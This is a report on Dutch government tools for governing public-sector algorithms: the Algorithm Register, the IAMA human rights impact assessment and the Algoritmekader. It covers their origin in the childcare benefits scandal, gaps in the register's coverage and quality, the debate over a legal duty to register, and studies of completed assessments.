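# Dutch government algorithm governance tools: the Algorithm Register, the IAMA and the Algoritmekader

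## Why the Netherlands registers government algorithms, and what must be registered

The Dutch government has three main tools for governing its own use of algorithms. The Algorithm Register (Algoritmeregister) is a national public website where government bodies describe algorithms they use. The IAMA (Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes) is a questionnaire that a group uses to discuss how an algorithm affects human rights. The Algoritmekader is a government-wide framework of requirements, measures and instruments for using algorithms responsibly. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (Ministerie van BZK, hereafter the Interior Ministry) commissioned all three for municipalities, provinces and water boards as well as central government.

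### The benefits scandal and the call for a register

The register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire). For years officials trusted computer models that assessed citizens automatically, and the state wrongly branded tens of thousands of people as fraudsters, according to the Dutch IT news site Computable. Some of the algorithms were prone to ethnic profiling. In April 2026, *Motie van het lid Mathlouti* (Mathlouti, 2026) put the number of affected children at about 120,000 and rising.

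On 19 January 2021, during the debate on a parliamentary inquiry into the scandal, eight members led by Jesse Klaver of GroenLinks tabled a motion, *Motie van het lid Klaver c.s.* (Klaver, Azarkan and colleagues, 2021). They pointed out that deleting nationality from a risk model does not end discrimination, because place of birth, postcode or IP address can stand in for it. They asked the government to ban nationality, ethnicity and place of birth from every risk model, profile and blacklist, including self-learning ones. They also asked for a register describing which algorithms the government uses, for what purpose and on which datasets, so that anyone could check them for discrimination. For that check to work, each entry has to name the data used, because readers cannot otherwise spot a stand-in for nationality.

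A week later, the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2021), the independent auditor of central government, published *Aandacht voor algoritmes*. Almost every ministry had told the auditors that its core department had no good picture of the algorithms in use. The auditors found mostly simple algorithms and no fully self-learning ones. They wrote their own assessment framework because they knew of no concrete instrument for testing an algorithm, and they advised the cabinet to give citizens insight into algorithms and a place to take their questions. In October of that year, Dassen (2021), in *Motie van het lid Dassen c.s.*, asked the government to make the register, which did not yet exist, compulsory for public bodies.

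The cabinet launched the Algorithm Register in December 2022 with 109 algorithms, according to the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter to parliament of 7 July 2023. A letter from a later state secretary, the Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), dates the launch to early 2022. This report uses December 2022 because the first letter was written seven months after the launch and links the date to a count of entries. By spring 2026 the register held 1,424 entries.

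In the 2023 letter, the Ministerie van BZK also identified what had gone wrong. Developers worked without clear criteria set in advance, design choices were checked too late, and supervisors could not do their work because they did not always know whether an algorithm was in use or how it worked. The ministry intended the framework to remedy the late checks, with the IAMA as one of its recommended measures, and the register to address the lack of transparency.

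### An algorithm need not be AI

The Court of Audit defines an algorithm broadly as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when calculating the answer to a question or the solution to a problem. This includes calculation models, decision trees and self-learning systems.

The register is just as broad in practice. Its Publication Standard, which lists the fields an entry should fill in, uses the running example of a traffic light that works on a simple decision tree in a fictional municipality. The real entries in spring 2026 include a model that forecasts bicycle traffic and software that removes personal details from documents. Only some of the registered systems count as AI under the EU's AI Act. The state secretary wrote in 2023 that simple systems outside the Act had also led to effects such as discrimination when government used them, which was the ministry's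 reason for including them.

### Three categories, and a fourth for exceptions

The register's guidance, the Handreiking Algoritmeregister, sorts algorithms in this wide sense into categories, and the government expects publication for only some categories.

Category A consists of high-risk AI systems, as the AI Act defines them, and category B consists of impactful algorithms. The Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2025) gives a working definition of impactful algorithms as those that have direct legal consequences for the people concerned or influence how the government classifies a person or group. Category B includes automated risk selection, in which an algorithm chooses the people or files that get extra scrutiny. The February 2026 edition of the *IAMA* (2026) also refers to the guidance for its definition of an impactful algorithm, so the boundary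 of category B matters outside the register too. Category C holds all other algorithms that a body chooses to publish. The Finance Ministry adds a category D for algorithms to which an exception applies.

Exceptions differ by field. The Defence Ministry exempts every algorithm with a military purpose. For criminal investigation, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2025) describes organisations judging case by case what they can share and keeping an internal record of what they withhold. Retired algorithms don't have to be registered either. The Health Ministry (Ministerie van VWS) had planned to publish a risk model for nursing and personal care, but its inspectorate stopped using the model, so under the guidance the ministry no longer had to register it. People affected by a model before it was retired may therefore find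 no record of it in the register.

### When the AI Act's high-risk rules apply

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it operates on its own in a listed field, such as biometrics, employment, education, migration or access to essential services, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. Providers and users of high-risk systems have extra duties. Under the original Act, these were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2027 for systems inside regulated products.

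Both dates have since changed. On 24 July 2026 the EU published the "Digital Omnibus on AI", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act. It entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed fields and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. In the regulation's recitals, the legislators blamed the delay on late technical standards and late national supervisory structures. They also wanted to narrow the definition of "safety component", which can take some product systems out of the high-risk class.

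Dutch statements from before July 2026 that give August 2026 as the starting date are therefore out of date. The delay matters less for the register than it seems, because the ministries agreed in 2023 to register at least their high-risk systems by 2025, regardless of the European timetable. Category A also depends on how the Act classifies a system, and a government body can work that out before the duties apply.

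### The categories in practice

In early 2025 Six Dijkstra, a member of the Tweede Kamer (the lower house) for the party Nieuw Sociaal Contract, complained there that the register still had very few entries. A motion asked each ministry for a plan to register its category B algorithms, and the ministries' replies in mid-2025 show how they apply the categories in practice.

The Finance Ministry's reply is the most informative because the ministry oversees both the Tax Administration and the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de minister en de staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025), the Tax Administration, Customs, the benefits agency and the policy department had no algorithms in category A. In category B, the Tax Administration had 84, Customs 48, the benefits agency 26 (after grouping similar ones) and the policy department 8. A register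 limited to high-risk AI would have contained nothing from the part of government where the scandal arose.

The ministries of Justice and Security and of Asylum and Migration together counted 10 high-risk systems and 22 impactful algorithms. The Defence Ministry reported that it knew of no high-risk systems. Most of its units had finished looking, but some had not, and the search for impactful algorithms was to run until the end of 2025. Its two entries at the time, a dashboard on the readiness of the armed forces and a program for blacking out documents, were both in category C.

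A borderline example of an "impactful" algorithm is the decision tree that the Health and Youth Care Inspectorate (IGJ) uses to rank new care providers for attention. The Inspectorate registered it as impactful in the Algorithm Register, under the title *Business rules for new healthcare providers (NiZo)*. The tree takes no decision, so it hardly has direct legal consequences, but it does classify providers into those an inspector should look at sooner and those who can wait. Many care providers are organisations rather than people, but the Finance Ministry reads category B as covering impact on both citizens and organisations, and on that reading the Inspectorate's choice is sound.

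Government bodies choose the category themselves, and they apply the categories differently. The municipality of De Fryske Marren has classified as "impactful" a text assistant that helps staff write memos. Amersfoort has put a pilot that turns recorded interviews with benefit recipients into reports under "other algorithms", although the pilot seems closer to a decision about a person's income. A count of entries by category therefore reflects how bodies judge their own algorithms as much as what those algorithms do.

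### One entry, field by field

The Ministerie van BZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024) groups the visible fields into three blocks: general information, responsible use, and operation. The website will not publish an entry without the six compulsory fields: name, short description, organisation, status, contact details and publication category. A second group of fields always appears, and the public sees "Field not filled in" where a body leaves one blank. The remaining fields are hidden when empty. The Inspectorate's entry on its decision tree, in the version of 12 January 2026, follows this order.

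**General information.** The entry gives the theme (health), the status (in use), the starting month (January 2022), an e-mail address and a link to a public website. According to the short description, a new provider fills in a form at the CIBG, the agency that receives the notifications. The form then goes to the Inspectorate's system, NiZo, and the decision tree helps set its priority.

**Goal and impact.** The Inspectorate has limited capacity and has to choose which providers to supervise first. It may ask those it selects for more information or visit them. Under the Standard, this field should cover such effects of an algorithm that works as intended.

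**Considerations.** Here a body should weigh advantages against disadvantages, name the alternatives and include any ethical considerations. The Inspectorate argues that fixed rules make selection systematic and easy to follow, and that without them selection would depend too much on individual interpretation. It therefore mentions an alternative briefly, but no disadvantage, such as the possibility that the rules rank a risky provider too low.

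**Human intervention and risk management.** An inspector always makes the final decision on a visit or other follow-up. The entry's only sentence on risks states that the Inspectorate reviews the rules periodically and adjusts them if necessary. The entry names no specific risks, although the Standard suggests considering ones such as discrimination and poor explainability.

In the legal basis field, the Inspectorate cites the Wtza, the law that requires new care providers to report themselves. The field covers the legal basis of the whole process that uses the algorithm, so a filled-in field does not prove that the law provides for the algorithm itself.

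**Impact assessments.** The entry's heading lists a DPIA, the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for risky processing of personal data. Further down, the Inspectorate explains that it did only a pre-scan, a short check on whether a DPIA is necessary, and carried out no DPIA because it saw no significant risk to people's rights and freedoms. Someone browsing the list of entries sees only the heading and would count this algorithm as assessed. The list still showed "DPIA" after the Inspectorate changed the entry again on 16 April 2026.

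The algorithm uses data from the notification form. It first checks whether the provider falls under the Inspectorate's supervision, then applies the relevant rules, which together determine the provider's priority. Each report shows the score and the characteristics behind it, and the rules can differ between care sectors. The entry does not list the rules or the answers that raise a provider's priority. It also gives no supplier, although a body that built its own algorithm should write "internally developed" in that field.

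An outsider can learn from the entry that the ranking exists, where its information comes from and that a person makes the decision. The entry only partly meets the test that Klaver and colleagues set in 2021, because it names the dataset but not the variables, which a reader would need to check for proxies for protected traits. There may be a good reason to withhold the variables, since a provider who knew the rules could fill in the form to suit them, but the entry doesn't give one.

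### Who writes an entry, who checks it and who is responsible

Each organisation that uses an algorithm registers it, so the Standard requires five entries if five municipalities use the same software. At the Interior Ministry (BZK), the unit that owns the algorithm leads the work, and the ministry's own chief information officer advises and checks, according to a BZK planning letter about its algorithms. The Justice Ministry has a project group that helps its organisations write in plain Dutch.

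Three bodies provide outside scrutiny. The Government Audit Service (Auditdienst Rijk, ADR), central government's internal auditor, examined a sample of register entries at the Interior Ministry's request. According to Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), it found that organisations are not always sure whether an algorithm's developer or user should register it, and it advised the ministry to issue clear guidelines. The Court of Audit independently investigates individual algorithms, and in May 2025 it criticised one at the benefits agency. Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reported on 5 December 2026 that the agency still uses this algorithm and has not registered it. Since 2023, the Data Protection Authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP), the privacy regulator, has also coordinated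 the supervision of algorithms that put fundamental rights at risk.

No national law requires government bodies to register their algorithms. In ministers' letters, the Justice Ministry counted 32 algorithms that it "must" publish and the Defence Ministry referred to a publication duty, but these duties rest on agreements between ministries and on motions in parliament. The Interior Ministry (BZK) acknowledged in the Standard that no field is truly compulsory without a legal duty, and in September 2025 State Secretary Van Marum declined to propose one for the time being.

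The Interior Ministry is still in charge of the tools in late 2026. Its central government chief information officer, the CIO Rijk, commissioned the ADR's audits of the register and the framework, which came out in October. It is less clear which politician is responsible for the tools, because more than one now handles digital policy. The minister wrote the covering letter to the Ministerie van BZK's *ADR interim-rapport Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (BZK) 2026* (2026), dated 27 November, also on behalf of the ministry's own state secretary. Willemijn Aerdts, whom Beelen interviewed that summer for *De agenda van staatssecretaris Willemijn Aerdts* (2026), holds a separate post as state secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty. Because the tools stayed with the Interior Ministry, its own state secretary is more likely than Aerdts to answer for the register. Members of parliament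 also find the division of digital duties confusing. Parties across the house called for more coordination in November 2026, according to *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie* (Reijner, 2026).

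## How complete the Algorithm Register is

The register could be incomplete because algorithms that belong in it may have no entry, or because existing entries may lack information specified in the Publication Standard. Members of parliament have argued mostly about missing entries. The best evidence comes from a government audit published in October 2026 and concerns the quality of existing entries.

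### A growing count without a known total

The register had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a letter of 9 September from the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2025). The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) gives 1,034 for July 2025, 1,306 for December, 1,421 for April 2026 and 1,450 for 5 June 2026. Growth has slowed, with government bodies adding 272 descriptions between July and December 2025 and 135 in the following five months. A deadline for high-risk systems at the end of 2025 may explain part of the difference.

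None of these figures shows how much of the government's algorithm use the register covers. Calculating that requires the total number of algorithms that belong in the register, and in mid-2025 several ministries were still drawing up the inventories needed to establish it. The total also changes, and the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat (2025) warned that its first estimate might not hold because it was using more and more algorithms and AI. If government bodies adopt new algorithms faster than they describe them, coverage can fall even as the number of registered algorithms rises.

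An entry does not always correspond to one algorithm. The Tax Administration had dealt with 39 algorithms by June 2025 and, after grouping some of them, published 35 entries. Municipalities that share a software package each write their own entry for it.

In June 2026 the register held 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 impactful algorithms and 757 others. More than half of the entries were in the last category, which government bodies fill voluntarily and which does not count towards the ministries' promises.

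The Algorithm Register's dashboard also lists which organisations have published algorithms. It counted 513 affiliated organisations in June 2026, but an organisation can join without describing any algorithms. More than four in ten of the 342 municipalities had published nothing, and nearly 60 had not joined. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht had none. Eleven of the twelve provinces had published, but only six of the 25 safety regions (which organise fire services and disaster response) and two of the 25 regional public health services had.

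Having no entries does not prove that any are missing, because a small municipality may use no high-risk or impactful algorithms. That explanation is less convincing for a city the size of Maastricht, since Asten, a far smaller municipality, has 13 entries.

An outside survey can count the algorithms in use without relying on the register. *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), examined how often selected central government organisations used AI and how they classified and controlled its risks. The survey is now two years old and covered only AI. Much of the register consists of simpler systems, so even an updated survey would provide a total for only part of the register.

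### Two deadlines

Ministries promised to register all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025, and most planned to add their impactful algorithms by the end of 2026. The housing ministry, the Ministerie van Volkshuisvesting en Ruimtelijke Ordening (2025), had one entry in the register when it set out the usual timetable. It planned to finish its inventory and publish every high-risk system and at least one impactful algorithm in 2025, then publish the rest in 2026.

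Outsiders cannot easily check whether the ministries met the first deadline. Some had nothing to register. The Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport (2025) reported that it used no high-risk algorithms, as did the Finance Ministry. The 41 high-risk entries in June 2026 came from all levels of government, and there is no count of high-risk systems in use to compare them with.

The second deadline is 31 December 2026. The government repeated this deadline for central government's risk selection algorithms, most of which count as impactful, in a letter of 10 July 2026 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat, *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering*, 2026). It did not say how many of them still had to be registered.

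The ministries had started from very different positions. The prime minister's ministry (AZ) had found one impactful algorithm, registered it and considered the job finished. The Economic Affairs Ministry (EZ) was working towards an updated register by March 2026. The Infrastructure Ministry had three entries, all voluntary. At the Health Ministry, three agencies were still looking for impactful algorithms. A fourth, the healthcare authority NZa, had found six and planned to publish them by the end of 2025. One of them, which classifies patients' need for mental health care, had already been the subject of a court case.

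The clearest figures come from the Ministerie van Financiën (2025), which reported both what its organisations had found and what they had published by June 2025:

| Organisation | Impactful algorithms found | Entries published | Plan for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs | 48 | 48 | Finished |
| Tax Administration | 84 | 35 | 2025 |
| Policy department | 8 | 10, including other categories | 2025 |
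| Benefits agency | 26, after grouping | 5 | 11 in 2025, the remainder in 2026 |

Customs had published its whole list before the benefits agency had published a fifth of its own. The benefits agency had another 20 algorithms in the voluntary category, which it would publish only after the impactful ones.

Even where the plans work, an algorithm can be in use long before it appears in the register. The Health and Youth Care Inspectorate has used its decision tree for new care providers since January 2022. The tree is missing from the Health Ministry's July 2025 list of published algorithms, so it was in use for at least three and a half years before the public could read about it in the register.

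### The benefits agency's unregistered algorithm

One example of a missing entry is "Persoonlijk begeleiden" (personal guidance), an algorithm that the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, has used since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a large amount of childcare benefit. According to a news agency report in Dagblad010 on an investigation by de Volkskrant, the agency can offer a personal adviser to parents who need help reporting changes in their pay or living situation on time. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the agency had found through the algorithm.

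The agency uses the algorithm to prevent debt, not to penalise anyone. In May 2025, however, the Court of Audit found serious flaws. It was concerned that the agency could use what parents told their advisers for other purposes, such as supervision or fighting fraud. Advisers made notes of their conversations with parents who accepted help, and colleagues who investigate misuse could read those notes.

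On 5 December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not registered it. With an entry in the register, investigators would still have had access to the notes, but parents and their lawyers could have seen that the algorithm existed. The fields on considerations and risks would also have been an obvious place to address the problem.

It is less clear whether the agency has broken its own plan. The algorithm influences which parents the agency selects for attention, so it appears to fit the definition of an impactful algorithm. In June 2025 the Finance Ministry counted 26 such algorithms at the agency but did not name them. If this one is among them, the plan gives the agency until the end of December to publish it. If it is not, the agency either left out an algorithm that the Court of Audit had criticised a month earlier or judged its impact too low for category B, and either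 would cast doubt on the inventory.

### What existing entries leave out

The Government Audit Service examined 37 register entries from ten central government organisations in a study that Digital Government, the government's news site, announced on 23 October 2026. According to Gemeente.nu, the auditors found that organisations almost always filled in the administrative fields properly, but that most of the substantive fields did not follow the Publication Standard. Under "considerations", organisations listed almost only advantages. They left the impact assessment field empty in two thirds of the entries, and an outsider could not follow a third of the entries at all.

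The sample is small and covers only central government, so the percentages are rough and may not hold for municipalities. The more important finding is that organisations fill in their name and contact details correctly but fall short on the fields a reader would use to judge the algorithm. The Inspectorate's entry on its decision tree fits this pattern.

An empty impact assessment field may mean that the organisation did no assessment, did not need one, or did one and failed to mention it. A filled field can also mislead, as the DPIA heading in the Inspectorate's entry does. The auditors' figure of two thirds therefore measures what organisations disclose, and the actual share of algorithms without an assessment could be higher or lower.

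In October 2023, ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister*, a user study for the Interior Ministry, recommended reducing the number of empty and badly completed fields. People interviewed for it said that filling the register and the quality of its entries were among the biggest challenges. The auditors found much the same problems three years later, after more than a thousand entries had been added.

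They also found that five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they buy, which helps to explain missing entries. Two of the five called this a blind spot. An organisation that buys software may not know it contains an algorithm, or may assume the supplier will describe it. An inventory that starts with the organisation's own developers will miss such systems, even if the developers answer carefully. Gemeente.nu pointed out that this is especially relevant to municipalities, which often rely on suppliers' software.

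### Staff shortages and fraud as reasons for gaps

Ministries attribute most of the delay to staff shortages. The housing ministry noted that many agencies have few ICT specialists and also need them to modernise old systems. The finance ministry blamed the benefits agency's delay partly on scarce capacity and partly on the development of new algorithms. The privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has observed that smaller organisations more often lag behind because they have limited capacity to both use and control new technology. It urged the new cabinet to invest in the register and the Algoritmekader.

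The staff shortage is real, and it is a fair reason for a small municipality to be late, but a weaker one for the benefits agency. An agency with enough staff to develop new algorithms could describe them as part of that work, and it could start with the algorithms that auditors have already criticised.

Registration can also save work later. In Digital Government's *How to gain more insight into your own algorithms?* (2026), staff of the consumer and markets authority ACM said the register had helped them see which algorithms their organisation used and why. This is one organisation's account on a government website, but it fits the Court of Audit's 2021 finding that almost every ministry lacked such an overview.

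The other defence is fraud prevention. In July 2026 the government argued that a body may have reason to leave out some information, or not give it in full, if potential fraudsters could misuse details of the selection criteria. This is plausible for a model that picks tax returns for checking, because a taxpayer who knew the threshold could stay just below it.

But the argument applies only to particular details. It does not justify leaving out the whole entry, and the government did not claim that it did. A body can withhold the exact criteria and still publish the algorithm's purpose, the categories of data, the human check and the impact assessment. The argument applies even less to "Persoonlijk begeleiden", which is used to find people to help.

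### The argument over a legal duty

An earlier cabinet had planned to make a register compulsory by law, at least for high-risk algorithms. The register started without such a law, and parliament has since tried to fill it by passing motions.

In June 2023, Dekker-Abdulaziz's motion led ministries to commit to registering new high-risk AI systems immediately. Six Dijkstra's motion of February 2025 asked each ministry for a plan for its impactful algorithms. The government cites that motion and one by Van Nispen as reasons public bodies are now registering their risk selection tools. Motions put political pressure on ministers, but citizens and regulators cannot enforce them against a municipality or an independent agency.

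In a committee debate on 28 January 2025, members therefore asked the government to explore a legal duty to register algorithms. State Secretary Van Marum replied in September that he did not consider one appropriate "at this moment (yet)", because the register was growing and ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of the year. He added that organisations had become more aware of the risks and that the AI Act had made it clearer which systems needed extra transparency. He also expected work on algorithmic decisions and automated selection to make registration more urgent for the organisations concerned.

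Van Marum's main alternative to a law was supervision. He wrote that complete and correct registration depends on it. He wanted to turn the Algoritmekader into a standard that IT auditors could check compliance with. The leaders of a public body would then account for the audit result to their elected council or other governing board, which would also give the national regulators a basis for their work. He had also asked the Government Audit Service to test the quality and completeness of the register.

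The results of that test, published a year later, weaken his case. The auditors found poor content in central government, where ministers have most control, and half of the organisations had no process for purchased algorithms. The planned supervision is also limited, because an auditor can report that an entry is missing, but without a legal duty the organisation does not have to add it.

A law requiring registration would not supply ICT staff, and organisations could still fill in the easy fields well and the difficult ones badly, as they do now. Parliament would also have to define "impactful" more tightly than the current guidance does, because organisations classify similar systems differently.

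The strongest argument for a law is that it could settle who has to register. The Infrastructure Ministry works directly with five parts of its organisation on registration and leaves the other bodies under its responsibility to comply with the motions themselves. Municipalities have no legal deadline for registering. A law could cover all of these bodies and specify whether the developer or the user has to register a purchased algorithm. Van Marum's reply left open the possibility of a law later, and the audit he commissioned has weakened the argument that the voluntary approach only needs more time.

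### The EU database will cover only part of the gap

The AI Act will introduce a narrow legal duty to register. Under Article 49, a public body that wants to use a high-risk AI system in one of the Act's listed fields must first register itself and its use of the system in an EU database. It must link to the provider's entry and summarise its fundamental rights impact assessment and, if one was required, its DPIA. If the provider has not registered the system, the public body may not use it.

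Registrations for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that the public cannot see, and systems for critical infrastructure go into a national register. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, so public bodies will have little to enter before then.

The database will require public bodies to disclose assessments of the systems it covers, which many bodies now leave out of the Dutch register. It will not require them to register impactful algorithms outside the high-risk class, such as those of the Tax Administration, Customs and the benefits agency. Most of what parliament has been asking about would still have to be covered by a Dutch legal duty.

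### Telling the person affected

Before the national register existed, scholars already disagreed about what such registers can achieve. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service* (2020), the philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers that Amsterdam and Helsinki had just opened as a model for other cities. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021), pointing out that the two cities had listed only a limited number of systems. They also argued that such registers make government AI seem normal by removing it from its political context, and called the result "ethics theater".

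The national register partly supports both sides. Most of its entries are outside the categories that matter most, and the benefits agency, whose scandal led to the register, is still behind. But Customs has described all 48 of its impactful algorithms, which is hard to dismiss as theatre. Cath and Jansen's criticism is more persuasive about what happens after publication, because a description of an algorithm doesn't help a citizen change a decision, and most people have no reason to look for it.

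Even a complete register would inform the public about algorithms without identifying the people they select. Someone who receives a demand for repayment could not use it to find out whether an algorithm selected their file, and they need to know that before they can object to the selection.

In a motion, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra asked the government to follow the Data Protection Authority's advice and always inform citizens when a partly or fully automated risk selection concerning them had led to a decision. The two members wanted letters to citizens to mention the selection clearly and list every way to object or complain. They also asked the government to work out the details with the regulator and report back within three months.

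In its July 2026 reply, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat pointed to two forms of general information. Central government would register its risk selection algorithms by the end of the year, and organisations that process personal data for such selections would say so in their privacy statements by 31 December. The motion had asked for individual notice, but on that the government was waiting for a policy study on algorithmic decisions and the General Administrative Law Act, which governs how Dutch authorities take decisions. It expected to report the results to parliament before the end of 2026.

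The motion covers only selections that lead to a decision, so someone whom an algorithm picks for a check may never hear about it if the official finds nothing wrong. The same could be true of a parent whom "Persoonlijk begeleiden" identifies, since an offer of help is probably not a formal decision.

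## The IAMA: assessing an algorithm's effect on human rights

An IAMA helps an organisation decide whether to use an algorithm and on what conditions, whereas a register entry describes the algorithm to outsiders. Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis of Utrecht University wrote the first version for the Interior Ministry in 2021. They wanted people from different disciplines, such as lawyers, data scientists and policy staff, to discuss the algorithm together, and the organisation to record its reasoning so that it could account for the decision later.

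### The four parts of the 2021 version

The 2021 version has 57 questions in four parts, and each question comes with suggestions for who should join the discussion. The English translation, *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2022), lists a project leader, a legal adviser and an expert on the policy field as participants throughout.

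Part 1 has 8 questions about why the organisation wants an algorithm. The team describes the problem, the goal, the public values at stake, the legal basis and who is responsible. It also explains why a method without an algorithm would not be enough. The goal has to be precise enough to measure the algorithm against later. For example, "protection of national security" is too vague, but analysing indicators of terrorism risk at specific locations is precise enough.

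Part 2 has 23 questions about the data and the algorithm, including bias, accuracy and whether the data represent the people concerned. Part 3 has 19 questions about use, covering what staff do with the output, how it affects citizens, how the organisation will communicate about it and what auditors can do.

Part 4, on human rights, has only 7 questions but is the core of the assessment. It relies on facts gathered in the earlier parts. For example, a team that has not defined the problem in Part 1 cannot judge in Part 4 whether solving it requires the algorithm.

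### Part 4, with an invented example

In Part 4 the team identifies the rights that the algorithm affects and checks whether specific legislation applies. It then judges how serious the interference is, whether the algorithm works, whether a milder alternative exists and whether the interference is proportionate. The following example is invented, including its numbers, but its reasoning follows the guidance in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), the explanatory document to the second version of the IAMA.

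A municipality pays welfare benefits to 4,000 people, and 200 of them (5%) receive the wrong amount because of an error in their file. Staff can review 400 files a year, which they pick at random, and they find about 20 errors. A supplier offers a model that ranks files by the chance of an error, and in a test on old files its top 400 contained 60 errors. A quarter of the recipients were born abroad, and errors are as common in their files as in those of other recipients.

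**Which rights does the model affect?** According to the guidance, algorithms almost always affect equal treatment, data protection and procedural rights, such as the ability to contest a decision. The team can add one or two others that fit the policy field. Here it concentrates on equal treatment, because half of the people the model selected were born abroad.

A lawyer has to check whether specific legislation settles the matter. The Dutch ban on racial discrimination applies to social security, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has a decision framework for risk profiles. If these rule out the model, the municipality cannot use it. The example assumes that they leave the question open.

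**How serious is the interference?** The team considers how close the affected interest is to the core of the right, and how far the algorithm restricts it. An app that suggests a quieter cycling route scores low on both, because the choice of route is a minor part of personal autonomy and the cyclist can ignore the advice. Unequal treatment on a protected ground is nearly always serious. The model uses the number of recent address changes, a proxy for country of birth, which it does not use directly. Among people whose files were correct, it selected 19% of those born abroad and 6% of the others, so the team calls the interference serious.

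In a test on old files, the model finds three times as many errors as random selection. Because the interference with human rights is serious, one test is not enough, so the team asks for a second test on recent files, which gives the same result.

**Is there a milder means?** The team compares the model with random selection and with a version that leaves out address changes:

| How staff choose 400 files | Errors found | Correct files reviewed, recipient born abroad | Correct files reviewed, other recipients |
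|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 95 of 950 (10%) | 285 of 2,850 (10%) |
| Original model | 60 | 180 of 950 (19%) | 160 of 2,850 (6%) |
| Model without address changes | 45 | 98 of 950 (10%) | 257 of 2,850 (9%) |

The original model fails at this step. The revised one finds fewer errors but removes most of the unequal treatment, so the municipality cannot call the original necessary.

**Is the interference proportionate?** The revised model finds 25 more errors a year than random selection, but the municipality has to process the data of all 4,000 recipients to rank them. The model costs €30,000 a year to maintain and audit. If the average error is €600, the extra errors are worth €15,000, and the team would have good reason to advise random selection. If the average error is €3,000, they are worth €75,000, and the team could defend the revised model. The original model would still fail,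 because its extra yield does not justify a serious inequality that the municipality can avoid.

The team can see from the numbers which facts it needs, but it still has to judge how much inequality or intrusion to accept for a correct payment. A municipality that had compared only the number of errors found would have chosen the original model.

### Fifteen guided assessments

Two studies commissioned by the Interior Ministry show how government bodies use the IAMA. The first, "IAMA in Actie", published in English as *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024), followed 15 assessments, one of which was still unfinished at the time of the report. The participants included seven municipalities, the Tax and Customs Administration and the Marechaussee, the Dutch military police.

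According to the study, participants who had doubted the usefulness of the IAMA were always positively surprised afterwards. They valued hearing how colleagues in other roles had made decisions, and felt they better understood why fundamental rights mattered. But they found the process slow at times and some questions irrelevant, struggled to get everyone they needed into the sessions, and did not always know when an answer was good enough. Some organisations that wanted to take part could not tell whether their technology contained an algorithm or affected fundamental rights. Straatman and colleagues therefore recommended a short pre-scan to check whether a full IAMA was worthwhile.

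The praise is weaker evidence than the complaints. Utrecht University, which made the IAMA, and the Rijks ICT Gilde, a government IT team, guided the sessions and collected the feedback. Muis helped write both the tool and the study. The organisations had volunteered, and the ministry, which first invited only municipalities, widened the invitation when too few applied. A peer-reviewed article, *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), draws on the same 15 assessments, and its authors work at the university's Data School, so it does not independently confirm the findings.

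In Government.nl's interview *FRAIA in Action*, Julia Straatman said that an IAMA often remains a one-off exercise. She mentioned Rotterdam as a good exception. The city does a pre-scan for every algorithm, and someone has to sign off on the IAMA's results and answer for them.

### What ten completed forms contained

In the second study, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) of the consultancy Hooghiemstra & Partners scored 570 answers in ten completed IAMAs from five organisations. They rated an answer complete if it covered every element of the question with a reasoned explanation, sufficient if it covered the main elements without much support, and incomplete if it was missing or did not address the question.

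| Part of the 2021 version | Complete | Sufficient | Incomplete | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why | 54% | 14% | 27% | 5% |
| 2. Data and algorithm | 37% | 18% | 39% | 7% |
| 3. Use | 57% | 19% | 18% | 6% |
| 4. Human rights | 46% | 11% | 35% | 7% |

Four of the ten IAMAs were high quality. The other six had many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords. In Part 2, the researchers accepted many missing or brief answers because the organisation had given the information in a separate privacy assessment. Without this allowance, Part 2 might have scored even worse.

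In Part 2, teams often answered questions about bias by describing the quality of their data, although accurate data can still reflect discrimination. Others named the person who checks the data but left out what the check found. In Part 4, teams most often fell short on necessity, because they had not looked into alternatives or ways to reduce the harm. Some teams' only argument that an algorithm was effective was that it improved on the old way of working, and they did not show that it could achieve its goal.

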